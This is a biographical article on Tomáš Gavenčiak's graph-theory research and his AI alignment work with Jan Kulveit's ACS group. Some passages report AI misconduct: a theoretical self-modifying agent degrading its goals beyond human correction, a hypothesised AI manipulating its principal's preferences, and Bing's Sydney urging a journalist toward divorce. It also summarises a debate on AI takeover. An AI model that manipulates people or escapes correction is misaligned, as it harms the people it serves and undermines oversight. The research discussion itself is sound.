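# Tomáš Gavenčiak: from graph theory at Charles University to the Alignment of Complex Systems group

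## What did Gavenčiak study at Charles University, and what did the doctoral thesis prove?

Tomáš Gavenčiak is a Czech computer scientist who trained in graph theory at Charles University in Prague and later moved into AI alignment, research on making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Gavenčiak and Jan Kulveit were the core of the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) when it was announced in 2022. At university, Gavenčiak studied mathematical games in which cops chase a robber around a network.

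Gavenčiak took three degrees at Charles University, all in the Department of Applied Mathematics of the Faculty of Mathematics and Physics. Jan Kratochvíl supervised all three theses, which are about pursuit games. For the bachelor's degree, in June 2007, Gavenčiak studied a single cop hunting a single robber in *Hry na grafech* ("Games on graphs"; Gavenčiak, 2007). For the master's, in September 2009, Gavenčiak made the robber infinitely fast and answered a question that Fedor Fomin and colleagues had left open the year before, in *Hry na grafech ve vztahu k zdvihovým parametrům grafů* (Gavenčiak, 2009). Fomin and Petr Hliněný reviewed the doctoral thesis, which Gavenčiak defended on 2 June 2016. The university's repository lists it as *Studium strukturálních a složitostních otázek teorie grafů*, but the text is in English. *Structural and complexity questions of graph theory* (Gavenčiak,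 2016) gives an overview of pursuit games and presents three results, each of which also went into a paper with co-authors.

### The game

A graph here is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some pairs of them, like street corners and the streets between them. Nowakowski and Winkler proposed the cops-and-robber game on graphs in 1983, and Quilliot did so independently. According to Gavenčiak's master's thesis, *Games on graphs with respect to width parameters* (2009), they were motivated by the search for a person lost in a cave system.

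One player places some cops on vertices of a graph, and the other then places the robber. They take turns, cops first. On each turn, every piece belonging to that player either stays put or moves along one edge. Both players can see where all the pieces are. The cops win if one of them lands on the robber's vertex, and the robber wins by escaping forever. The cop number of a graph is the smallest number of cops that can always catch the robber on it.

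One cop is enough on a path, which is a row of vertices with an edge from each to the next. The cop starts at one end and walks towards the other, and the robber cannot get past and eventually runs out of room. On a ring of four vertices, the robber can always evade one cop by starting on the opposite vertex and staying opposite, stepping the same way round when the cop moves and waiting when the cop waits. Two cops can win on this ring in a single move by starting on opposite vertices, because both remaining vertices are next to a cop.

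Nowakowski and Winkler also worked out which graphs one cop can win on. They are the graphs that can be reduced to a single vertex by repeatedly deleting a vertex v that has a neighbour adjacent to all of v's other neighbours. A path can be reduced this way from its ends, but the ring of four has no vertex to start with. Earlier work had shown that the longest chase on a graph where one cop can win takes at most n − 3 moves, where n is the number of vertices, and there were examples that take n − 4. In the bachelor's thesis, Gavenčiak proved that the maximum is n − 4, except on tiny graphs such as a path of four vertices, which takes two moves.

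### Fifteen cops on a string graph

The intersection graph of a collection of shapes has a vertex for each shape and an edge between two vertices exactly when their shapes overlap. If the shapes are intervals on a line, it is an interval graph. For example, a timetable gives an interval graph with a vertex for each lecture and an edge between lectures that clash. If the shapes are curves in the plane, it is a string graph. String graphs are a very broad class that includes every planar graph (one that can be drawn on paper without crossing edges) and the intersection graph of any connected regions in the plane.

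At a workshop in Banff in October 2012, and on other occasions, researchers had asked whether such geometric classes have bounded cop numbers, meaning that some fixed number of cops is enough for every graph in the class. No fixed number is enough for all graphs, because some graphs with n vertices need about √n cops. Gavenčiak proved in the thesis that 15 cops always win on any connected string graph. This bound had appeared a year earlier in a conference paper, *Cops and Robbers on String Graphs* (2015), where it improved on the group's previous figure. The full proof is in *Cops and Robbers on Intersection Graphs* (Gavenčiak, Gordinowicz and colleagues, 2016).

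The proof builds on an older one by Aigner and Fromme, who showed that three cops are enough on any planar graph. Their main tool is the fact that one cop can guard a shortest path between two vertices. The robber's "shadow" is the path vertex that is as far from one chosen end as the robber is, or the other end if the robber is farther away than the path is long. Each move changes the robber's distance from the chosen end by at most one, so the shadow also moves by at most one step. One cop can catch the shadow, because one cop wins on a path, and can then keep up with it. If the robber then steps onto the path, the robber and the shadow are on the same vertex, so the cop catches the robber.

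On a planar graph, two guarded paths with the same endpoints form a fence around the robber. A third cop guards a new shortest path through the enclosed area, which confines the robber to one side of it. Two of the three paths fence in that smaller area, so one cop is free to guard the next path. Because the area shrinks each time and the graph is finite, the cops eventually catch the robber.

This fails on string graphs, because the robber can cross the fence without ever standing on it, by occupying a curve that crosses one of the path's curves and leaving on the other side. So the cops have to guard the path and all its neighbours. Gavenčiak and colleagues do this with five cops. A "sheriff" follows the shadow as before, with two "deputies" on the path vertices just ahead and two on those just behind. Suppose the robber is about to step onto a vertex q next to a path vertex p. The robber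 could move from q to p one move later, and the sheriff already guards the path, so the sheriff must now be within two steps of p. One of the five cops is therefore on p and can catch the robber on q. Three fences with five cops each use 15 cops in total.

The bound of 15 is probably not very good, and it is interesting mainly because it shows that a bound exists. The same paper gives a string graph that needs three cops but none that needs more, so the true maximum is between 3 and 15. Gavenčiak and colleagues established more firmly where boundedness stops. If each shape may consist of separate pieces, or if the shapes are solid balls or cubes in three dimensions, no fixed number of cops is enough for the whole class. Line graphs show this for shapes in separate pieces. Each edge of any graph can be represented as a pair of points on a line, so that edges sharing an endpoint overlap. The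 cop number of the resulting graph is at least half that of the original, and the original's can be arbitrarily large.

The bound also implies that any string graph with no cycle of three or four vertices can be coloured with 16 colours so that adjacent vertices differ. In such a graph, each cop can threaten at most one of the vertices next to the robber, since threatening two would complete a cycle of three or four vertices. If every vertex had 16 or more neighbours, the robber could therefore always escape 15 cops, which contradicts the bound. So some vertex has at most 15 neighbours, and the same is true of the graph that remains each time such a vertex is removed. Colouring the vertices in the reverse order of their removal then takes at most 16 colours.

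Das and Gahlawat (2024) later took up the question the earlier paper had left open, showing in *On the Cop Number of String Graphs* that 13 cops are enough. They noticed that four cops can guard a path instead of five if it is strictly shorter than every alternative route through the robber's territory, because the robber then has fewer ways to approach. They arranged the chase so that whenever two teams confine the robber, one of them is guarding a path of this kind. This gives 14, and a further refinement saves one more cop. The colouring bound also falls, from 16 to 14. Their strategy still starts from the five-cop guard and the three teams.

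### A robber of unlimited speed

One cop always wins the ordinary game on interval graphs. The game becomes hard when the robber may run any distance in one turn, along any route that does not pass through a cop. To block even one point on the line, the cops must stand on every interval that covers it. Any number of intervals may cover a point, so no fixed number of cops is enough for all interval graphs.

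The thesis proves that an algorithm can determine in polynomial time whether a given number of cops has a winning strategy in this game on an interval graph. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which is too many to run in practice.

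For a fixed number of cops, a straightforward algorithm decides whether they can win. It lists every arrangement of the pieces, marks those in which the cops have already won, and works backwards. A position is won for the cops if it is their turn and some move leads to a won position, or if it is the robber's turn and every move does. With k cops on a graph with n vertices, there are about n to the power k + 1 arrangements. In the ordinary game on string graphs, 15 cops are always enough, so Gavenčiak and colleagues get an algorithm of order n¹⁶. Against the fast robber, the number of cops needed can grow with the graph, so the method no longer runs in polynomial time.

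Fomin and colleagues had shown that for any robber faster than the cops, the problem is NP-hard on several wider classes of graphs, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known polynomial algorithm. On interval graphs they had a polynomial algorithm for every finite speed, but their argument did not extend to infinite speed. Gavenčiak's 2009 master's thesis already answered their question, using an auxiliary "barrier game" that he invented. The proof in the doctoral thesis used a new tool, and the journal version, *Cops, a fast robber and defensive domination on interval graphs* (Dereniowski, Gavenčiak and Kratochvíl), came out only in 2019.

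The tool is defensive domination, a problem that Farley and Proskurowski introduced. The task is to place as few defenders as possible on a graph so that, whichever k vertices are attacked at once, k different defenders can respond, each from the attacked vertex or one next to it. Dereniowski and colleagues generalised the problem so that the possible attacks are given as a list, an attack may hit the same vertex several times, and some defenders may already be in place. The problem is hard in general, but on interval graphs they solve it with a greedy algorithm that works from left to right. For each attack on the list, the algorithm matches attackers to available defenders in order, always using the defender whose interval ends soonest. If any attackers remain unmatched, it takes the leftmost one, adds the defender that can reach it and extends farthest to the right, and starts again. An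 exchange argument shows that no smaller set of defenders would work, because wherever a supposedly better solution first differs from the greedy one, the greedy choice can be swapped in without making the solution worse.

In the chase, cops who are one step away from forming a barrier are in the same position as defenders who can answer an attack on every vertex of that barrier. At any moment, the robber can move freely within a stretch of line between two barriers. Dereniowski and colleagues show that any winning strategy can be rebuilt from two manoeuvres. In the endgame, the cops hold both barriers and cover everything in between. In a split, they hold both barriers while threatening several new ones, wait for the robber to commit to a place, and then close the barriers around it. The researchers use defensive domination to check whether there are enough cops for a given manoeuvre. A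 split never has to offer the robber more than 12 stretches, so the number of situations stays polynomial and working backwards is feasible again. The algorithm also produces a strategy that catches the robber in O(n³) turns.

The result shows that the problem is feasible in the theorist's sense, meaning that it can be solved in polynomial time. The algorithm would be impractical on all but tiny graphs, because twelve stretches with two ends each allow something like n²⁴ combinations. Before this result, Mehrabian had a polynomial algorithm for interval graphs that came within a factor of three of the right number of cops.

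### Marshals and hypergraphs

The rest of the thesis concerns hypergraphs, in which an edge may contain any number of vertices instead of two. Hypergraphs are useful for databases, for example, because a query links several variables at a time and a hyperedge can record which ones. This part of the thesis is more about finding the right definitions than proving a single theorem. Gavenčiak proposed and examined versions of three notions from ordinary graph theory for hypergraphs and pairs of hypergraphs. This work began with a paper by Gavenčiak, Adler and Klimošová (2013), *Hypertree-depth and minors in hypergraphs*.

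One of the notions is tree-depth, the smallest number of rounds needed to delete a whole graph when each round removes one vertex from every connected piece. A path of seven vertices takes three rounds if each round removes the middle vertex of every piece.

Another is the game of marshals and robber, in which each marshal occupies a whole hyperedge, including all its vertices. The marshals announce their next positions, and the robber moves before they arrive. If a single hyperedge contains all the vertices, one marshal wins at once, however many vertices there are. The game measures a hypergraph's structure: the hypergraph has "hypertree width" at most k exactly when k marshals can win without the robber ever regaining access to vertices he was cut off from. Researchers still use the game this way, for instance in *Rerootable Hypertree Decompositions* (2026).

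The last notion is the minor, a smaller graph made from a larger one by deleting vertices and edges and contracting edges. Contracting an edge merges its two ends into one vertex. Minors can be defined for hypergraphs in more than one way. In *Coloring hypergraphs with excluded minors* (2022), for example, contracting a hyperedge merges all its vertices into one.

In *On Homomorphism Indistinguishability and Hypertree Depth*, Scheidt (2024) slightly tightened Adler, Gavenčiak and Klimošová's definition of hypertree-depth to a "strict" version that never exceeds the original by more than one. Scheidt then proved that two hypergraphs satisfy the same sentences of a certain logic, up to a given depth k, exactly when every hypergraph of strict hypertree-depth at most k maps into both of them in the same number of ways. Grohe had proved the corresponding theorem for ordinary graphs and tree-depth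 in 2020.

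## What did Gavenčiak do between the doctorate and ACS?

Gavenčiak moved gradually from graph algorithms to AI alignment and worked on both for several years. Between the doctorate in 2016 and the announcement of ACS in 2022, Gavenčiak published on integer programming, worked on two software packages, modelled COVID-19 and co-wrote a theoretical paper about AI agents that can modify themselves.

Gavenčiak has listed past work at the Department of Applied Mathematics at Charles University, the algorithms group at ETH Zurich, the AI centre of the Czech Technical University, Google in Zurich, and CZ.NIC, which runs the .cz internet domain. The list has no dates, so any of these posts may have come before the doctorate. Gavenčiak kept an affiliation with Charles University after the doctorate. *Integer Programming in Parameterized Complexity* (2017), written with Knop and Koutecký, lists Gavenčiak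 under the Department of Applied Mathematics. The longer journal version, published by the same three in 2020 under the same main title, lists the university's Computer Science Institute instead.

At some point in these years Gavenčiak became an independent researcher with support from EA Grants. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the early work on AI alignment. The Centre for Effective Altruism started EA Grants in 2017 to give individuals and new projects small sums, usually under $60,000. Gavenčiak's award probably dates from 2018 or 2019. Gavenčiak is not among the 20 published recipients of the 2017 round, and described the support as recent when Rain and GameGym, two software projects from 2018, were also recent. The scheme's records may not settle the date. Ross (2019), in *Update on CEA's EA Grants Program*,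 wrote that staff had not kept well-organised records of applications and awards, and had sometimes promised grants verbally. At least one recipient waited about a year for the money. Ross, who had taken over the scheme in December 2018, thought another round unlikely.

### Integer programming

The simple algorithm for k cops on a graph with n vertices takes about n^(k+1) steps, so every extra cop multiplies the work by n. Researchers in parameterized complexity look for algorithms whose running time is some function of k, which may grow very fast, multiplied by a fixed power of n. They call such an algorithm fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, n^(k+1) is 10³³, while an FPT running time of 2ᵏ · n² is about a billion.

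One way to find an FPT algorithm is to translate the problem into an integer program, which consists of unknown whole numbers, constraints on them and a quantity to minimise. Lenstra showed in 1983 how to solve these programs when there are few unknowns, even if the numbers in them are large. The constraints mark out a region of space. If the region is wide in every direction, it must contain a point whose coordinates are all whole numbers. If it is thin in some direction, only a few parallel slices of it can contain such a point, and the algorithm searches each slice in the same way, with one dimension fewer. Translating a problem into an integer program whose number of unknowns depends only on k therefore gives an FPT algorithm.

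Researchers have since found many other methods for integer programs, but Gavenčiak and colleagues thought people in parameterized complexity understood little beyond Lenstra's. They wrote a reference guide to the methods, with the running time, strengths and limitations of each, and then applied them to graph problems. The 2017 version has three of these case studies and the journal version has five.

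In all of them, k is the graph's neighbourhood diversity. Two vertices are twins if they have the same neighbours, apart from each other, and the neighbourhood diversity is the number of groups of twins. If whether two guests at a party know each other depends only on which of five firms they work for, the graph of who knows whom has a neighbourhood diversity of at most five, however many guests come. The size of each group and a small table of which groups know each other are enough to describe the graph.

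In one of the problems, capacitated dominating set, the goal is to choose as few guests as possible to act as hosts. Every other guest needs a host they know, and each host can look after only a certain number of people. Twins differ only in how many people they can look after, so the best hosts in a group are those with the largest capacity. A solution therefore only has to specify how many hosts to take from each group, and how many guests those hosts will look after in every group, including their own. That makes about k² unknowns, instead of at least one for every guest. Each further host from a group adds no more capacity than the one before, so the region of allowed solutions is convex, as the fast methods require.

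Gavenčiak and colleagues solve this problem in k^O(k²) · log n steps, where O(k²) means at most some constant times k². They can reduce the first factor to k^O(k) by first letting the unknowns be fractions, which is easier, and then searching for whole numbers only near that solution, but the log n then becomes a power of n. Rounding the fractional solution is faster still, but may use up to k more hosts than necessary. Dom and colleagues had earlier given strong evidence that no FPT algorithm exists for this problem when k is treewidth, a more common measure of how far a graph is from being a tree.

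The choice of translation can matter more than the choice of problem. In sum colouring, the colours are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the aim is to give neighbours different colours while keeping the total as small as possible. Gavenčiak and colleagues give one translation with about 2ᵏ unknowns and k constraints, which takes time doubly exponential in k (an exponential of an exponential) to solve. Another has about 2ᵏ constraints as well, but it takes only k^O(k²) · log n time because its constraints overlap in a simple, nearly tree-like pattern and its cost splits into a separate cost for each unknown.

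One of the two problems that the journal version adds is again a game. A leader colours some vertices in advance, the remaining vertices act as players who choose their own colours, and the leader wants every stable outcome to use few colours. Solving this problem requires a type of integer program that can express "for every move there is a counter-move".

Gavenčiak and colleagues point out that all the paper's complexity results come from applying existing algorithms to new translations, and the paper contains no new algorithm for integer programming. They describe the algorithms for one of the main types of program as usually impractical. The paper is mostly useful as a guide for other theorists.

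### Rain and GameGym

Rain is a program for spreading a large computation over many machines. The user describes the computation as a graph of tasks, with edges that carry the output of one task to the next. A central server hands the tasks to "governors", one on each machine, which send data directly to each other and start the processes that do the work. According to Rain's *Overview*, the developers designed it for graphs of hundreds of thousands of tasks, written in Python, C++ or Rust. In this early release, the scheduler followed rules of thumb, CPU cores were the only resource it could take into account, and the failure of one governor could crash the server.

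Gavenčiak named Rain as one of their own projects, but others also worked on it, and it is unclear how much Gavenčiak contributed. Rust Digger's *rain_core* (2018), a catalogue entry for Rain's core library, names Ada Böhm. It dates the library's first release to June 2018 and version 0.4.0 to that September.

GameGym is closer to alignment. It is a Python library for describing games, including those with hidden information or simultaneous moves, and computing good strategies for them. It comes with rock-paper-scissors, the prisoner's dilemma, one-card poker, and Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid simultaneously. Its main algorithm plays a game against itself many times and gradually shifts towards the moves that would have worked better. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the algorithm's average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither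 player can gain by changing strategy alone. The library can also measure how much a perfect opponent would win against a given strategy.

*Game Gym*'s developers also wanted it to be "a base for robust value learning experiments". Value learning, which Gavenčiak listed as a current research interest, is the problem of getting an AI system to learn what people want, for example from how they behave. The library includes a simple routine for learning values that are weighted sums of known features. The installation notes mention December 2018, and the developers were then still looking for users.

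### Agents that modify themselves

In November 2020 Gavenčiak published a paper directly about alignment, *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, with Jakub Tětek of the University of Copenhagen and Marek Sklenka of Oxford. They asked whether an AI agent that can change its own program will keep its original goals. Steve Omohundro had argued that it will, because a future version with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. Everitt and colleagues proved a version of this in 2016 for a perfectly rational agent that judges possible futures by its current goals. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak showed that the guarantee can fail badly if the agent is even slightly imperfect.

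In their model, the agent acts in steps and receives between 0 and 1 units of value at each. To the agent, a unit one step away counts for only γ units now, where γ is less than 1, and a unit two steps away counts for γ². The most it can get in total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. At any step it may also rewrite itself in any way. Tětek and colleagues then consider an agent that may miss the best action but always finds one whose value is within a small margin ε of the best.

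Suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01. The agent considers a change to its program that will make it useless from step 67 onwards. By then this will cost 10 units, which is everything. But the agent multiplies that loss by 0.9⁶⁶, which makes it just under 0.01 today, so the change is within its margin of error and it may go ahead. In general, the value that the agent can lose from step t onwards is

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

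which grows exponentially until nothing is left to lose. The less the agent cares about the future, the faster this happens. With γ at 0.99, it would take more than 900 steps.

Other imperfections are much less dangerous. Tětek and colleagues looked at agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong goals, slightly wrong beliefs about the world or the wrong discount factor γ. These agents also lose value, but the limit on the loss does not grow with time. If the goals are off by ε, for example, the limit is 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 units out of 10 with the numbers above. The limit stays fixed because such an agent never makes a change that looks worse to it, so it repeats the same small error instead of adding new ones. If an agent combines any of these imperfections with imperfect choice, the loss can grow exponentially.

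The result depends heavily on discounting. Measured from the first step, even the total collapse at step 67 lowers the total value by less than 0.01, and it looks like a disaster only to people who are still around at step 67 and care about that step for its own sake. Tětek and colleagues measured from the later step because they wanted to know how the agent would perform for people in the future who share its original goals. They also assumed the worst case, in which the agent can rewrite itself completely, its mistakes are as harmful as the margin allows, and no human can correct it. They proved that a small limit on the error at each step gives no long-term guarantee, but they did not predict that real agents would deteriorate this way. They took the result as a reason for more research on keeping AI systems open to human correction.

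### COVID-19 and the link with Kulveit

During the pandemic, Kulveit co-founded the Epidemic Forecasting project and advised governments and the World Health Organization, according to *Jan Kulveit*, his profile from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Gavenčiak worked on estimating how much measures against COVID-19 reduced its spread, and published code on GitHub that adds seasonal effects to a model by Mrinank Sharma. A model without these effects may overestimate the impact of a measure introduced in spring, when warmer weather can also reduce infections.

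It is not clear when Gavenčiak and Kulveit began working together. Both took part in Epistea Lab, a Czech project on applied rationality. Kulveit listed the project while he was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so the two probably knew each other long before they announced ACS.

### How much does academia help alignment?

Gavenčiak also took part in a debate on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, about who is likely to solve the alignment problem. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argued that ordinary academics contribute a lot to AI safety because there are so many of them, even after a large discount for most of them working on something else. Several readers thought the discount should be larger. One estimated that people in effective altruism were doing about 70% of safety work, weighted by value.

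Gavenčiak, commenting as gavento, also wanted a larger discount, at least for the core problems of alignment, but agreed that some mainstream research helps significantly, especially work on foundations. He distinguished improving a whole field, such as through better tools and basic models, from working on a particular problem within it. A well-developed field makes every related problem easier. But as the field grows it branches, and a smaller share of the new work is relevant to any one problem, unless that problem is one of the field's main interests. Gavenčiak therefore expected the returns to general academic research to fall much faster than those to dedicated safety research.

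This forecast was a sketch without numbers, and it assumed that neither alignment nor something close to it would become a main interest of AI research. Gavenčiak was unsure how likely such a shift was. Another commenter was more hopeful about academia, and expected progress on fundamental questions to come by chance from researchers free to choose their own topics. ACS later combined the two approaches as a university group working on alignment full time.

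## What did Gavenčiak and Jan Kulveit set out to study at ACS?

Gavenčiak and Kulveit set out to study alignment in a world of many agents, where people, companies, states and AI systems all have goals and some are parts of others. Most alignment research at the time was about one AI system and one person or developer, and ACS thought this left out too much of the problem.

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group published its plans in 2022, no later than 9 June, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two connected sites where alignment researchers post informal work. The post describes Kulveit and Gavenčiak as the core of the group, with Mihaly Barasz and Gavin Leech as initial collaborators. Leech also helped write the post.

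Sources differ slightly on who founded ACS. In the podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Daniel Filan introduced Kulveit as co-founder and principal investigator, and Kulveit's MATS profile also describes him as "co-founding" the group. But in the interview, Kulveit called it a research group "I founded after I left FHI", the Future of Humanity Institute. None of these sources names another founder. Gavenčiak is the obvious candidate, but the announcement describes him only as part of the "core".

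### A university group with a nonprofit

ACS is part of the Center for Theoretical Study (CTS), a small interdisciplinary institute at Charles University. CTS lists Kulveit as a theorist of complex systems and AI alignment. His colleagues there include a sociologist of science, a philosopher interested in Husserl and Heidegger, and a mathematical physicist who studies phase transitions. A nonprofit also supports ACS, which gives it more flexibility and lets it pay competitive salaries.

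ACS wanted easy access to what academics know, which it thought the LessWrong community sometimes underrated. It thought parts of academic culture were dysfunctional and others very good, and expected its critics to help it keep to the good parts. Another reason was that independent research can damage an academic career, and ACS expected working with the group to do much less damage. It could also supervise master's and doctoral dissertations, so students could work on alignment as their main doctoral programme.

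The group described itself as fully funded when it started. Much of the money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022), which asks panels of evaluators to recommend grants. The fund recommended $425,000 for ACS in the first half of 2022, payable to Epistea, a Czech nonprofit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed another $243,500, most of it from a parallel programme called Lightspeed Grants. The fund recommended $64,000 in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and $706,000 in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), including a $306,000 pledge to match other people's donations. One panel of three evaluators recommended $689,000 of the 2025 total, and the main panel of six recommended the other $17,000. The fund's process deliberately favours projects that at least one evaluator is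 excited about, so the large total does not mean that the evaluators generally agreed about ACS.

### Alignment interfaces

ACS calls the boundary between two systems with different goals an alignment interface. A developer, for example, has one with its AI system and another with the government, and each interface has its own alignment problem. Researchers usually choose one interface and ignore the rest of the world, which is reasonable if the problems hardly affect each other. Someone might try to align the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's) with its creators and assume that the AGI will then sort out politics.

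ACS thought there was a substantial chance that the problems interact strongly. One of its examples was an AI that is good at modelling and persuading people. Suppose its developers succeed in making it do exactly what its owner wants. If the owner wants to win an election, the AI can try to persuade voters, so solving the problem at one interface has made it worse at another. ACS also expected proposals for truthful AI to affect several interfaces.

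These examples show that interfaces can interact, but not that the effect is strong enough to change what most alignment researchers should do. The announcement presented that stronger claim as a judgement about probabilities and illustrated it with three research topics.

### Hierarchical agency

Kulveit calls something an agent if describing it in terms of its goals is short and efficient. "The cat is chasing the mouse" is far shorter than a physical description of the cat. By this test, a company and its employees are all agents, as are a country and its politicians, or a social movement and its followers.

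Game theory describes how agents on the same level interact, such as two companies or two countries. It gives precise meanings to ideas like threat, cooperation and defection. ACS wanted an equally good theory of the relationship between an agent and the agents inside it, which it called "vertical game theory". The theory should express what it means for a company to want its employees to be more loyal, or for a team and its parent company to compete for the same person's loyalty.

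Kulveit's example of a cult shows why this is hard. The standard way to describe what someone wants is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. A devoted member's utility function already agrees with the cult's, so comparing the two functions shows no conflict, and the member approves of the arrangement if asked. Yet the member seems to have lost some agency to the group. The formalism should capture that loss and distinguish a cult from a well-functioning family, whose members become more capable by belonging to it.

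Social choice theory, the mathematics of voting and combining preferences, can turn the employees' preferences into a decision, but it cannot easily describe what the company wants from the employees. Its output is also typically something like a contract, not another agent, so the theory cannot simply be applied again one level up. Kulveit wants a theory in which the whole is the same kind of thing as its parts and which doesn't single out any level as the real one.

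Models of markets do capture influence in both directions, since traders move prices and prices influence traders. But the traders interact only through bids and offers, while people in a company also talk, advise each other and make private deals. Kulveit also worried that parts with less computing power could be outcompeted. Filan pointed out that one such model avoids this by giving every bidder a regular income, so that even an unlucky one can eventually bid again. Another candidate was Cartesian frames, a way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment, developed by Scott Garrabrant and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Kulveit objected that the objects in this framework have no goals, so it cannot express what a cult wants its members to become.

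One reader of the announcement replied that organisational economists already have a lot of game theory about firms, managers and contractors, though they have found few simple solutions. ACS had acknowledged partial answers in economics and several other fields, but thought a general theory was missing.

Kulveit's main reason for connecting this to AI was that companies and states treat people well partly because they need them. At present, people do most of the thinking in these organizations. If a company gradually moves that thinking to AI, it can keep acting as an agent while its people lose their bargaining power. He compared this to countries that live off oil or diamonds, which tend to be less democratic because the state depends less on its citizens. Filan objected that Norway and Australia are rich in resources and democratic. Kulveit answered that such countries typically had decent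 institutions first, and that he expected only a correlation.

Kulveit called the theory a moonshot because inventing game theory had taken some of the best mathematicians of the last century. Progress has been slow. ACS planned to publish longer write-ups within months of the announcement, but according to Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), several attempts at a good introduction never got past drafts. Instead, he published a conversation in which he explains the idea to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Few other people work on such questions. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, lists Kulveit's post in an area with an estimated five to ten full-time researchers.

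### A principal who wants several things

The principal is the person or group that an AI is supposed to be aligned with. Many alignment proposals assume that the principal has consistent preferences, but people's preferences are often inconsistent. ACS described the problem with a toy model. A principal H has parts p₁, p₂ and so on, which have the same beliefs about the world but want different things. A mechanism Σ, such as voting, combines their preferences. An alignment procedure f takes H and produces an AI agent, A = f(H), in the hope that A will be aligned with H.

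For example, suppose three parts of a person vote on how to spend the evening. The ambitious part prefers work to rest and rest to friends. The tired part prefers rest to friends and friends to work, and the sociable part prefers friends to work and work to rest. Two of the three prefer work to rest, two prefer rest to friends, and two prefer friends to work, so whatever the AI arranges, two of the three parts prefer another option. The AI could follow whichever vote came last, try to find a compromise, or ask what the person would want after more thought. Each of these could count as alignment with H, and they can lead to very different evenings.

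ACS also worried that an apparently aligned AI might try to make its principal more consistent, because a consistent principal is easier to satisfy. If the AI persuaded the tired part to put work first, work would win every vote, but the person might be worse off. ACS thought this kind of pressure could be dangerous and that too few people were studying it.

A later essay, *The self-unalignment problem*, asks whether alignment is reflexive, meaning whether a person is aligned with themselves by the same standard a proposal uses to call an AI aligned with that person. It concludes that they usually are not, and criticises people who assume that an aligned AI will surely know how to handle a person's inner conflicts.

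Kulveit's favourite real example was Sydney, the code name of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to convince a New York Times journalist that his marriage was empty and he should get divorced. Kulveit did not dispute most people's view that this was blatant misalignment, but Microsoft had told the chatbot to be engaging, and the journalist got the good story he presumably wanted. If there are enough conflicting wishes and no rule for resolving them, almost any behaviour is aligned with one of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had long ago proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Kulveit did not consider it a solution, and pointed out that it has no equations.

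### Ecosystems of AI services

The last topic in the announcement came partly from Eric Drexler's *Comprehensive AI Services*, which describes advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent. ACS imagined an ecosystem of AI systems that vary in power, specialisation and agency, none of them powerful enough to take over the rest. It wanted to know which kinds of system selection would tend to favour, and whether patterns of interaction could start to behave like agents with their own goals without being designed to. ACS called such patterns "molochs".

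In comments collected on the Alignment Forum page *All of Tomáš Gavenčiak's Comments + Replies*, Gavenčiak proposed measuring how work shifts from humans to AI by tracking the share of costs that goes to AI in quantitative trading, coding and advertising. Gavenčiak expected the transition in most fields to be less sharp than in chess, and also considered whether an AI could be stronger alone than with a human's help. In principle, extra thinking should not make a system worse, because the system can ignore bad advice. But if the human's advice is much worse than the AI's in 99.9% of cases, and the system cannot reliably recognise the other 0.1%, the human may well make the system worse.

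### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought ACS was approaching the problem badly. He wrote that the interface between AI developers and one AI is "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal" than any other, and different in kind. A lab has to stop its staff from selling its code, for instance, but that takes none of the skills needed to build an AGI that does not destroy the world. He thought nobody had a reasonable plan for building such an AGI, and suspected that people were therefore turning to problems that looked easier, then drawing a neat diagram to suggest that these were related to the hard one. He did not object to people working on AI governance if they admitted that it could not succeed without a technical solution.

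Kulveit replied that he and Yudkowsky really disagreed about continuity. He thought Yudkowsky imagined a sharp boundary between AI systems too weak to help with alignment and systems strong enough to kill everyone. Kulveit expected mostly gradual change, in which people with good enough oversight could notice danger and slow down. He also expected the most powerful AI to be much weaker than the rest of the world combined, which would resist a takeover. Politics would have become very strange by the time AGI arrived, he argued, so researchers could not assume it would stay the same. He therefore thought it was an implausible and dangerous plan for one leading team to build an aligned AGI and have it settle politics for everyone. He accepted that he would be much more pessimistic about ACS's work if he shared Yudkowsky's view.

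Other readers, including one who had reacted much as Yudkowsky did, were not convinced that the disagreement was mainly about continuity. Another said that Kulveit was combining separate assumptions: that AI will improve slowly, that models which behave very differently are far apart, and that a model can be too weak to be an existential threat but strong enough to help substantially with alignment. Any of these could be true without the others. Kulveit responded with a series of questions, asking, for example, whether outsiders wouldn't try to influence alignment work if AI systems inside the labs were doing much of it and the whole of society was arguing about AI. This is a good reason to expect politics to affect the technical problem, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had a plan for solving it.

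Gavenčiak defended the group differently, in a comment beginning "The concept of 'interfaces of misalignment'". Gavenčiak wrote that the idea was meant to raise the question of what it means to align a whole complex system, which may not be aligned with itself, instead of one part of it. It was not mainly about governance, though the labels in the announcement's diagram might have misled people. Gavenčiak criticized looking only at developers and one AI because "we do not really know what the 'goal of AI alignment' is", and described the usual idea of success as informal and rather simple, one that could be caricatured as "not losing right away".

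Gavenčiak gave an example of an outcome that is hard to classify as winning or losing. Human preferences might survive and spread, but change so much that people today would find the result repugnant, even though people had endorsed every step. Gavenčiak conceded that a broader view might only seem to add a second problem to the first, but said it could also show more clearly what people want.

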